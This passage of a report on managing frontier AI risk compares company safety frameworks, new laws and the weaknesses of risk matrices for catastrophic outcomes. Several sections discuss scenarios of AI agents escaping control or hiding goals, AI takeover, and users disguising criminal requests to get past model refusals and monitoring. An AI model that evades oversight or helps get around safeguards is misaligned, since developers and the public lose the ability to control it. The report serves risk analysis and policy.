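| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
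| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The gap between the median score and the score of the combined best answers is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can copy risk committees and audits from banks but mostly have not. In risk analysis, even the combined best answers score poorly, perhaps because nobody has yet invented the methods.

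Some of the lowest scores concern the largest risks. Nine companies scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

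The grades are based on companies' documents, so a careful company that publishes little may score below a careless one that writes well. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. They publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can check the judgements.

These figures are from the 2026 revision. In the original version, the top score was 35 per cent and the best answers combined came to 52 per cent. Anthropic's 34 per cent is still based on the May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with one that no longer includes a promise to pause development unilaterally, and published its reasons at length.

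### The claimed gains, one by one

Few companies yet name owners for their AI risks. Only Microsoft clearly delegates them to particular senior executives, and nine of the twelve companies scored 25 per cent or less on ownership. Only G42 has a formal risk committee of managers. Anthropic has a "Responsible Scaling Officer" who approves decisions to train and release models, but its policy doesn't make clear whether this person is meant to make the decisions or to challenge them. In the loss-of-control case, an officer who had approved the agents' training would be a poor choice to judge whether that training had gone wrong.

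There is not much of a common vocabulary either. Murray complains that AI developers have relabelled risk assessment as "red-teaming" and "evaluations", though he considers this merely confusing. Other terms differ in meaning. Ziosi and colleagues point out that security teams use "threat modelling" for the study of threats to a system, while AI developers sometimes use it for threats that the system poses to society. A hospital and an AI developer could therefore both complete a threat model but study different things.

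The term "marginal risk" causes more trouble. It means the risk a model adds to a baseline, and different developers use human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model or a competitor's current one as that baseline. Suppose two rival companies each release ten models, every release adds one hospital attack a year, and each company compares its new model only with the other's latest. Each can truthfully report a small increase every time, but after all 20 releases there are 20 more attacks a year.

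Outsiders can now compare companies' promises, which is a gain, but they still can't compare the danger. None of the twelve companies states its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past a model's refusals. Rankings of the companies also depend on what evidence the graders consider. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other conduct, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent.

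Companies have made more progress on audits. G42 promises a yearly audit by an outside firm, and Anthropic's 2025 policy promised one roughly every year. But Anthropic limited its audit to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, an auditor could confirm that the developer had run its scheduled tests for hidden goals in its agents without checking whether those tests could find any. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

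Audits also depend on who hires the auditor. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Auditors who can only prompt the model and read its replies tend to miss risks, but giving them access to its inner workings makes theft or misuse easier. Researchers have not agreed on how much access auditors should have.

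People outside the companies have found gaps in the frameworks early, but the companies have been slow to close them. In 2023 Ee and colleagues reported that leading developers had promised little on risk culture or on monitoring after release. Two years later, in a somewhat different group of companies, eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture, and nine did so on internal processes for spotting new kinds of risk after release. OpenAI had even gone backwards, as an early version of its framework set up a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, and the version that Stelling and colleagues graded did not.

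### What law and policy have taken over

Governments have started to require some of these practices, or to ask for them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it takes from risk management |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 | Risk models, acceptance criteria, safety margins, outside assessors, incident reports |
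| California's SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Published frameworks, a severity threshold, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with 1 January 2027 as its starting date | Published frameworks, incident reports |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal safety teams, technical controls, outside auditors, board oversight |

A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code calls for risk modelling with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues observe that it does not define them and that experts do not agree on what they are. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer can express the result as a range of probabilities and losses in euros, a cell in a risk matrix, or a word such as "moderate".

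The Code is more demanding about safety margins. A developer has to allow for the model improving after its assessment, for capabilities that tests miss, and for people getting around safeguards. The margin is meant to cover tricks like the one the gang used in the hospital attack. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often have no such margin.

California's law applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

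This definition clearly covers the loss of control and excludes the chatbot leak. The hospital attack may fall outside it even if 60 patients die, because the gang directs the model's work and a court could treat that as human oversight. The threshold is low enough to include disasters far smaller than the millions of deaths in Koessler and Schuett's examples, but the list of conduct omits some of the ways such disasters could happen.

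A California developer must also cover models it uses only internally. This matters for the loss-of-control case because no customer sees those agents. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know very little about how they decide to do so.

New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

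The White House accord calls for less detail and imposes no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

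The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance services and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because developers have paid for and controlled audits in the past. If all six companies meet their deadlines, they will have closed, at least on paper, several of the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues found.

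### Where AI practice fits the established process

Ziosi and colleagues listed the open problems at each stage of risk management. They sorted the problems into three kinds, because each kind needs a different remedy.

Some problems are failures of implementation, where people broadly agree on what developers should do, but developers do it unevenly or not at all. One such task is listing the foreseeable ways that criminals might misuse a model, which a developer in the hospital case could start tomorrow. Pressure from regulators or customers may be enough to fix problems like this.

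Others are misfits, where the established process depends on something that is not true of frontier AI. For instance, an organisation following the standards draws a boundary around the system it is assessing. This is simple enough for the insurer's chatbot, but the model underneath may also be running in thousands of other products, some of which other companies have modified, and there is no standard way to divide the responsibility. Better compliance would not solve this because the process itself has to change.

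The remaining problems reflect a lack of scientific consensus. The developer in the loss-of-control case most needs tests that stay valid as models become more capable, but nobody has settled how to design them. A regulator can require such tests, but designing them will take more research.

Of the 39 problems on the list, nearly half are misfits, about a third are failures of implementation, and most of the rest come from a lack of consensus. These proportions are a rough guide, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a stage with few listed problems may just have been studied less. If the sorting is roughly right, telling AI companies to follow the existing standards more faithfully would address only a minority of the problems.

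| Stage | Where AI practice fits | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Developers publish "model cards" that describe intended uses and limits | They set limits on what a model can do, as a stand-in for the probability and severity of harm |
| Identification | Lists of known AI risks and databases of past incidents | Companies concentrate on a model's abilities and pay less attention to the tools and access people give it |
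| Analysis | Extensive testing, some of it by outsiders | Test results show what a model can do, not how likely or severe the harm is |
| Evaluation | Thresholds that trigger safeguards or a halt | Few companies explain how they add up different risks to judge the model as a whole |
| Mitigation | Several layers of safeguards | Developers cannot assume that the most basic layer is the most reliable |

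The last row is the principle safety engineers use to choose between safeguards. A machine too weak to crush a hand is better than a strong one with a guard, and a guard is better than a warning label, because guards break and people ignore labels. The nearest equivalent to the weak machine is a model that never learned dangerous material because its developer removed it from the training data. Refusals and monitoring resemble the guard, and a model card resembles the label.

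The ranking only partly carries over to AI. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering training data can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model, though determined users can often restore it. The guards are weak too. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models that companies had already released. The developer in the hospital case would therefore need several layers of protection, and could not be sure in advance which would work.

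### Paperwork and protection

Critics worry that companies will produce documents instead of making their systems safer, and Ziosi and colleagues take this worry seriously. Documentation does not reduce risk directly, and they cite a study of model cards in which the sections on limitations and testing were among those that developers filled in least. They have a similar concern about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case can't rule out dangers that its writers have not thought of, so a persuasive one may make a company overconfident. Incident reports have also changed less than one might hope, since only a small fraction of the AI incidents in public databases led to any visible response.

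Defenders of written commitments usually argue that outsiders can at least check them. For example, the February 2025 draft framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July xAI released a model, Grok 4, that exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. Nobody could have made these criticisms if xAI had written nothing down, but the draft did not stop the release.

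Promises can be checked only while they stay specific. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to test. It also replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". Such changes might reflect lessons learned or accompany stronger internal practices, but Google DeepMind gave no clear justification that would let an outsider tell.

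The law may encourage this vagueness. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that writes "we will pause" takes on a legal risk that one writing "we may consider pausing" largely avoids. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, which would make it easier to see when a company weakens its commitments. Requiring every developer to make a minimum set of commitments would be a stronger remedy, because no developer could then lower its legal risk by promising less than the minimum.

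Some people defend vague language because developers are still learning which practices work, and a rigid promise can commit them to a bad one or distort their judgement of a risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks may suit a company that is using them to learn. Such frameworks are much less useful to a regulator or a hospital that wants to know what the company will do. On the whole, the reply to the critics seems right, but only for commitments specific enough to break, and only if somebody has the power to act when a company breaks them.

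Nearly all the evidence of improvement so far concerns documentation. Outsiders now have twelve frameworks to read, lawmakers have made some of the contents compulsory, and graders can identify exactly what a framework is missing. No study has shown that anyone is safer as a result. Stelling and colleagues suggest that catching up with the best practices would make a substantial difference to safety, but this assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk.

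That assumption would be hard to test by comparing companies. There are only twelve, they sell different products to different customers, and a company that looks harder for incidents will probably report more. The comparison is impossible for an irreversible loss of control, because a company that scores 8 per cent and one that scores 34 per cent have both had none. A decision to hold back a model on safety grounds would show that a framework can change what a company does, but it wouldn't show how much harm the delay prevented.

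Smaller harms are easier to study. The insurer could count wrong disclosures before and after it gave the chatbot an owner and a monthly review. The developer could hire testers to disguise criminal requests as the gang did, and measure how many its monitoring caught before and after an outside audit. If the share caught rose from 40 to 80 per cent, the share that got through would have fallen by two-thirds, from 60 to 20 per cent, which would be evidence of a better safeguard. But to show that fewer hospitals lost their records, someone would still have to collect reports from the hospitals and work out which attacks had involved the model.

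## Where does a catastrophe fall on a risk matrix?

When a company cannot measure a risk, its staff can often still agree on a category for it, such as "unlikely but severe", and a risk matrix turns that category into a priority. The method works least well for risks that are very unlikely but would cause very great harm, which is how many people would describe an AI catastrophe.

### A five-by-five example

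Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe a typical matrix for AI risks. The analyst scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1 per cent, and a likelihood of 5 means a chance above 90 per cent. A severity of 1 is a mild inconvenience to the user, and a severity of 5 starts at one death or $10 million in damage. The paper gives these values only as an illustration and leaves out the levels in between, so the middle categories below are invented.

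| Chance in a year | 1: mild inconvenience | 2: minor injury, or up to $100,000 | 3: hospital treatment, or up to $1 million | 4: permanent disability, or up to $10 million | 5: one death or more, or over $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 90% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: 50–90% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 10–50% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 1–10% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: under 1% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

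A 0.9 per cent chance of one death scores 5 (1 × 5). A 0.9 per cent chance of ten million deaths also scores 5, although the expected number of deaths is 90,000 instead of 0.009. A near-certain minor injury scores 10, and a near-certain mild inconvenience scores 5, the same as the 0.9 per cent chance of ten million deaths. No risk with a chance below 1 per cent can score more than 5, however many people it would kill.

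The insurer put the chance of a large chatbot leak at one in fifty a year, which is likelihood 2. If the leak would cost $3 million, it scores 8. The hospital attack, which is likely and would kill patients, scores 20. If the AI developer puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control at just under 1 per cent, that risk scores 5. A manager who worked from the highest score to the lowest would deal with the leak before the loss of control.

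The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides the risks. Koessler and Schuett point out that a more detailed description produces more entries, each with a lower rating. Suppose the developer sees a 4 per cent chance of losing control of its agents. As a single entry, this scores 10. If the developer instead lists five separate routes to the same disaster, each with a 0.8 per cent chance, the five entries each score 5 and rank lower on the list, although the overall danger is the same.

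### Cox's objections

In the best-known critique of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. Many of the other pairs receive the same rating even though one risk is much larger, as when one death and ten million deaths are rated the same.

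A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through one of Cox's examples, using a matrix from an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small one has negligible severity and is rated a "medium" risk, while the large one is rated "high". Over a week, the first machine loses 52.5 pounds of fuel (5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces), more than five times as much as the second. The matrix's ranking is wrong if total volume matters, but it might be right if the danger is fire, since a ten-pound puddle may burn where scattered drops would not.

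Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse events are rarer. As an invented example, a two-by-two matrix might count any chance above 50 per cent as high, and any loss above $5 million as high. It rates a risk "high" if both are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

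| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $1 million | Medium | $0.65 million |
| B | 40% | $3.5 million | Low | $1.4 million |
| C | 5% | $7 million | Medium | $0.35 million |

Risk B has the largest expected loss and the lowest rating. The three risks follow a pattern that Cox used, in which frequency falls steadily as severity rises, here by ten percentage points for each extra $1 million of loss. Every "low" risk that fits this pattern has an expected loss of at least $1.25 million, and every "medium" risk that fits it has a smaller one. Using the matrix to choose the larger of a low risk and a medium risk is therefore worse than tossing a coin, because the choice is always wrong.

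Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated. AI systems give out wrong information every day and sometimes leak private data, but they have never taken over the world. The correlation can be less neat than in the table, and the matrix would then get some comparisons right. But Cox's warning matters most when a company puts everything from daily nuisances to catastrophes in one matrix.

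### Why the bottom row is green

Cox also worked out how a designer should colour a matrix, usually with green for low priority, yellow for medium and red for high. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result for project managers. It rests on three requirements:

- Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one.
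- A small increase in likelihood and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red.
- Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least as far as a grid of rectangles allows.

These modest requirements mean that every cell in the lowest-likelihood row and the lowest-severity column must be green. They allow only one colour scheme for a three-colour matrix with three or four categories on each side.

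The bottom row must be green because it includes chances down to zero. In the example above, the bottom-right cell contains a one-in-a-billion chance of a single death, which is a smaller risk than many in the green corner on the left. Painting the cell red would class that risk as an emergency, but painting it green would class a 0.9 per cent chance of ten million deaths as routine.

Cox's proof assumes that both scales have a maximum, but "one death or more" has none. The bottom-right cell therefore contains some of the smallest and some of the largest risks on the matrix. No colour is right for all of them, so only different categories can solve the problem.

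Many designers of risk matrices do not meet even the basic requirements. In a review of published matrices, summarised in a Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) brief, most papers used colours inconsistently, and some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones.

### A test on infected blood

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's mathematical argument on real data in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, using twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. They took the frequency of each infection, mostly among blood donors, from Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996. They gave each a severity from 10 (very low) to 100,000 (very high) and multiplied severity by frequency to get a numerical risk. Then they placed the infections on a matrix with categories adapted from Britain's National Health Service and compared its ratings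 with the numerical risks.

The data suited the test well because the more severe infections tended to be rarer. HIV was very severe but infected about one donor in a million, while the milder Epstein–Barr virus infected nine in ten. Across all twelve infections, the correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, where −1 would mean that each more severe infection was also rarer.

The matrix did better than Cox's theory might suggest. Epstein–Barr, rated medium, had a numerical risk of 90, and no infection rated low had a risk above 3. Poor resolution was a bigger problem, because risks in the low category ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

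Vatanpour and colleagues found no reversed rankings among twelve actual infections, so they fitted a curve to the data and generated four hypothetical infections to fill a gap. Two of these fell in the medium category, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50. The real TT virus fell in the low category, although its risk was 3 by direct calculation and 10 according to the curve. The reversal that Cox described can therefore occur with realistic numbers.

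This is more reassuring for people who manage blood banks than for AI developers, because health officials had counts of infected donors and years of effort had already made the worst infections rare. The sample was also small, at twelve infections, and the severity values were matters of judgement. Vatanpour and colleagues advise against abandoning matrices, but think they should inform decisions rather than determine them. They also suggest that users first consider whether frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated. Users can expect a negative correlation for AI risks.

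### Repairs

Several repairs are available, and each deals with a different fault.

The first is a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the chance or the harm by a fixed factor, such as ten. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, found that a matrix with this scale distinguishes better between hazards of very different sizes. The arithmetic also makes more sense. Ordinary category numbers only rank the levels, so multiplying them has no clear meaning, as Krisper argues. On a logarithmic scale, adding the two level numbers is equivalent to multiplying the chance by the harm.

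Wisakanto and colleagues use likelihood levels that differ by a factor of ten, down to about one in a million. They combine these with six severity levels to give each risk a level from 0 to 9. Three of their rows show how likelihood and severity combine.

| Chance of at least | Least severe | | | | | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
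| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

In this matrix, the worst kind of harm scores 6 at a probability of one in ten million, while the mildest kind scores 4 at one in ten. Because each row has a lower limit above zero, the bottom row no longer has to be entirely green. But an analyst still has to decide whether the chance of losing control of AI is nearer one in 100 or one in 100,000.

Logarithmic scales are also hard to read, even for experts. The Winton Centre at Cambridge designed a matrix whose cells grow larger as the risk increases, to show that the steps are unequal. The British government adopted the shape for its 2020 National Risk Register. In the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, people who used the matrix correctly answered only 11 of 18 questions about comparing risks, so a clearer drawing solves only part of the problem.

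Designers can also add levels of severity. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, requires each axis to span every outcome considered possible. The five-by-five example meets this requirement only because its top band has no upper limit. Koessler and Schuett suggest adding a "global" level above "catastrophic". In one existing AI matrix, "catastrophic" begins at a single death, so the new level would separate ten million deaths from one. Covering everything from one death to the whole human population in tenfold steps would take ten bands. The guidance gives three to eight as typical, so a matrix of normal size needs larger steps.

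Krisper suggests that adding a more extreme level can also make people more willing to use the one below it, citing research showing that people avoid the ends of a scale. But severity and likelihood are still multiplied, so in the five-by-five example, a global catastrophe with severity 6 and likelihood 1 would score 6, below the near-certain minor injury.

To change the order, the designer has to give severity more weight than likelihood. Koessler and Schuett describe a matrix in which a global harm of middling likelihood gets top priority, while a major harm that is almost certain gets second priority. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, also gives severity more weight. It adds a likelihood score of at most 4 to a severity score of at most 6, so an unlikely harm of the worst kind gets 7 points (1 + 6), while a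 very likely harm of the mildest kind gets 5.5 (4 + 1.5).

If a harm has a moderate or high total but assessors have called it "unlikely", the proposal also requires them to confirm the low probability with experts and with the people the system might affect. Otherwise, a developer could lower the priority of any catastrophe just by calling it unlikely. But if severity gets enough weight, every imaginable disaster goes to the top, and the matrix no longer helps anyone choose between them.

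Koessler and Schuett also suggest replacing likelihood with vulnerability. The developer would rate how well its controls would stop agents from escaping and limit the damage, instead of estimating the chance that agents will try. It could also consider how fast the harm would develop. Analysts increasingly use this approach for rare and very uncertain risks, because they can inspect a control even when they cannot estimate how often it will be tested. The weakness is that a company may be highly vulnerable to events that will almost certainly never happen. An oil refinery, for example, has no defence against a meteorite, but its managers should not make meteorites their first priority.

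Designers can also include features of the harm other than its size. Stelling and colleagues quote a company framework that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and how hard the hazard is to observe. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, so permanent harm scores higher than temporary harm, a distinction most matrices ignore. But multiplication still lets a low likelihood offset high scores on the other factors. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as the maximum of 64 suggests, a permanent and undetectable disaster with the lowest likelihood scores 16 (1 × 4 × 4), the same as a frequent hazard that scores 2 on each of the other factors (4 × 2 × 2).

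These repairs don't help if users disagree about what the categories mean. Cox warned that two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Glen Alleman, a reader of the Eight to Late post, described a crewed spaceflight programme that deals with this by defining each of the five levels in specific engineering terms for each system, such as propulsion. An AI developer could likewise replace "likely to escape" with "gets past the barrier more than once in 100 staged attempts".

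### The case for keeping the matrix

Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with probability distributions and simulations like those in FAIR. That is good advice for the chatbot leak, but it is harder to follow for loss of control because the inputs would be guesses.

Koessler and Schuett know about many of these faults and still "strongly recommend" matrices to AI developers, because matrices are easy to use, help explain risks visually to executives and auditors, and let a company compare catastrophic risks with its financial, legal and reputational ones. A developer that records catastrophic risks in a separate research document may never weigh them against a product deadline.

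They also accept that a matrix contains moral judgements. A trillion deaths are worse than 100 million, but no formula can determine how either compares with lasting damage to the environment or to people's ability to tell truth from falsehood. They therefore suggest that developers might rate the sources of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe. For a terrorist attack with an engineered germ, the entries could be the safeguards that users might get around, and for an AI takeover, the dangerous abilities and tendencies that might emerge in a model.

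For the largest risks, a matrix seems most useful for deciding which safeguard to fix first. Developers can test whether a safeguard fails, and they will see many failures before a disaster. The matrix is little help in deciding whether to build the model at all, because that depends on the size of the whole risk.

### Is an AI catastrophe improbable?

Many AI experts would put the catastrophe higher than the bottom row, where it has been so far. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how bad they expected the harm to be over the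 next five years.

The scale covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them give an idea of the levels:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
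| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21 per cent for cyber attacks and weapons. The figure was about 17 per cent for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the risk closest to the loss-of-control case. When the experts assumed practical and cost-effective safety measures, that figure fell to 9 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

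A million deaths and $100 billion in losses fall at the same level of the scale, so an expert who expected an expensive wave of cybercrime and one who expected mass deaths could give the same answer. The lower levels are also uneven. A leak of 20,000 customers' records and an attack that kills 60 hospital patients are both rated "substantial", the first for privacy and the second for physical harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge such mismatches and recommend a separate study to improve the scale.

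The percentages are averages, and the experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. An average of 20 per cent could mean that every expert gave 20 per cent, or that half gave 2 per cent and half gave 38. The 18 risks also overlap, so adding up their percentages would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the experts were not asked to estimate.

The way the experts were selected may have raised the figures. They rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so each kind was rated by between 34 and 163 people, and those who study a danger or volunteer for a survey about it may worry about it more than others do. They also weren't chosen for their record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have given far lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. But the comparison is unfair to the experts, because a catastrophe in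 those tournaments could require 800 million deaths. That definition accounts for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

A catastrophe's score on the five-by-five matrix depends heavily on the probability estimate. The tournaments' figures belong in the bottom row, where a catastrophe scores 5. The experts' 21.5 per cent gives a likelihood of 3 and a score of 15. The score also depends on the period. A 21.5 per cent chance over five years is about 4.7 per cent a year if the danger is constant, which lowers the score to 10. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to specify the period for this reason.

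The study therefore makes "low probability, high impact" a poor default description of catastrophe, though it does not prove that catastrophe is likely. A developer that puts loss of control in the lowest-likelihood row is rejecting the panel's average judgement and should have to explain why.

### A refinery engineer's matrix

In MIRI's essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil tries to place human extinction on the kind of risk matrix that oil companies use. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, but the essay gives only its author's views.

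Refinery engineers sort risks by yearly probability, in factors of ten, and by severity, from first aid to death. In the essay's made-up examples, a valve has a one-in-ten chance of scalding a worker, and a toxic leak has a one-in-10,000 chance of poisoning one. For accidents that could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the engineers do longer studies and use an extended matrix. They look for the worst "credible" scenario, which could be a reactor explosion but not a meteorite strike.

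For AI, the author takes extinction as the worst credible scenario. The author thinks it extremely likely, but here uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording of the question. Even the extended matrix has no place for an outcome this severe and this likely, so the author says a larger one is needed. The essay then compares this probability with the far smaller chance of catastrophe that one Manhattan Project scientist was prepared to accept.

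The author concedes that the survey's figure covers the whole field of AI over an unspecified period, while a refinery's matrix shows the yearly risk of one operation. The exercise also leaves out the benefits of AI that works as intended, and the future lives that AI might improve or prevent. The author thinks that traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans, and uses them as aids to intuition. But the author argues that the risk would remain extraordinary even under questionable assumptions that made it a few orders of magnitude less likely.

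A rough calculation supports this, if one accepts the survey's figure of 5 to 10 per cent. If that risk is spread evenly over 50 years, it comes to between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent a year. Divided equally among ten developers, it is between about one in 10,000 and one in 5,000 a year for each. On the five-by-five matrix, this scores 5, the same as a near-certain mild inconvenience. On Wisakanto and colleagues' logarithmic matrix, in the column for the most severe harm, it scores 8 out of 9.

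## What happens to averages when a few losses dominate?

A risk matrix roughly estimates expected loss to rank risks, and a FAIR simulation calculates it. Expected loss is an average, which is a good basis for planning when most losses are fairly close to it. Some kinds of loss have a fat tail, where a few extreme events account for much of the total. One more such event can greatly change the average, a problem project managers had long before AI.

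### IT projects that cost many times their budget

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and American government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. It compares actual costs with estimates for the 4,677 projects where this was possible. The median project cost what its managers had budgeted, but the mean was 1.8 times the budget. The worst overrun was on a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

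The journal's *Author's clarification* (2023) reports that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects went over budget, and that 495 of those cost more than twice as much as planned. Those 495 are 26 per cent of the projects that went over budget, but only 11 per cent of all the projects.

The 495 largest overruns fit a power law. Each time the size of the overrun doubles, the number of projects that exceed it falls by about 60 per cent. On the fitted curve, about 200 of the 495 projects should cost more than four times their budget, 60 more than ten times, and 25 more than twenty times. The actual number above ten times was higher than 60. Frequencies fall much faster on the bell curve that many managers assume, so overruns this large would almost never happen.

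Flyvbjerg and colleagues found similar tails for small and large projects and for companies and government agencies. The true tails may be worse than those in their data. Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached shared their records, and those were probably the better-managed ones. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects.

They propose that this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part can spread to others. They tested the idea with a simulated project of 300 components. About half had no dependants, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget and passed the same overrun to every component that depended on it, and so on down the chain. The results had a tail similar to the real one.

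The simulation shows only that dependence between components could produce the tail. It allowed a single component to overrun by up to 280 times its cost, the largest overrun in the real data, and included two unusually well-connected components from the start. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation on real projects.

### The arithmetic of a fat tail

The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law. If *m* is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ. The exponent *a* is called the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail.

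The mean loss is *a* × *m* / (*a* − 1) if the index is above 1, and infinite if it is 1 or less. At an index of 1, losses above $2 million are half as common as losses above $1 million, and each further doubling halves the frequency again. Losses between $1 million and $2 million then add as much to the average as those between $2 million and $4 million. Every further doubling adds the same amount, without end, so the average is infinite.

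The average of all losses above a threshold *u* is *a* × *u* / (*a* − 1). For a hospital group that knows only that an attack will cost more than $10 million, the expected cost depends heavily on the index:

| Tail index | Average loss above *u* | If *u* is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5*u* | $15 million |
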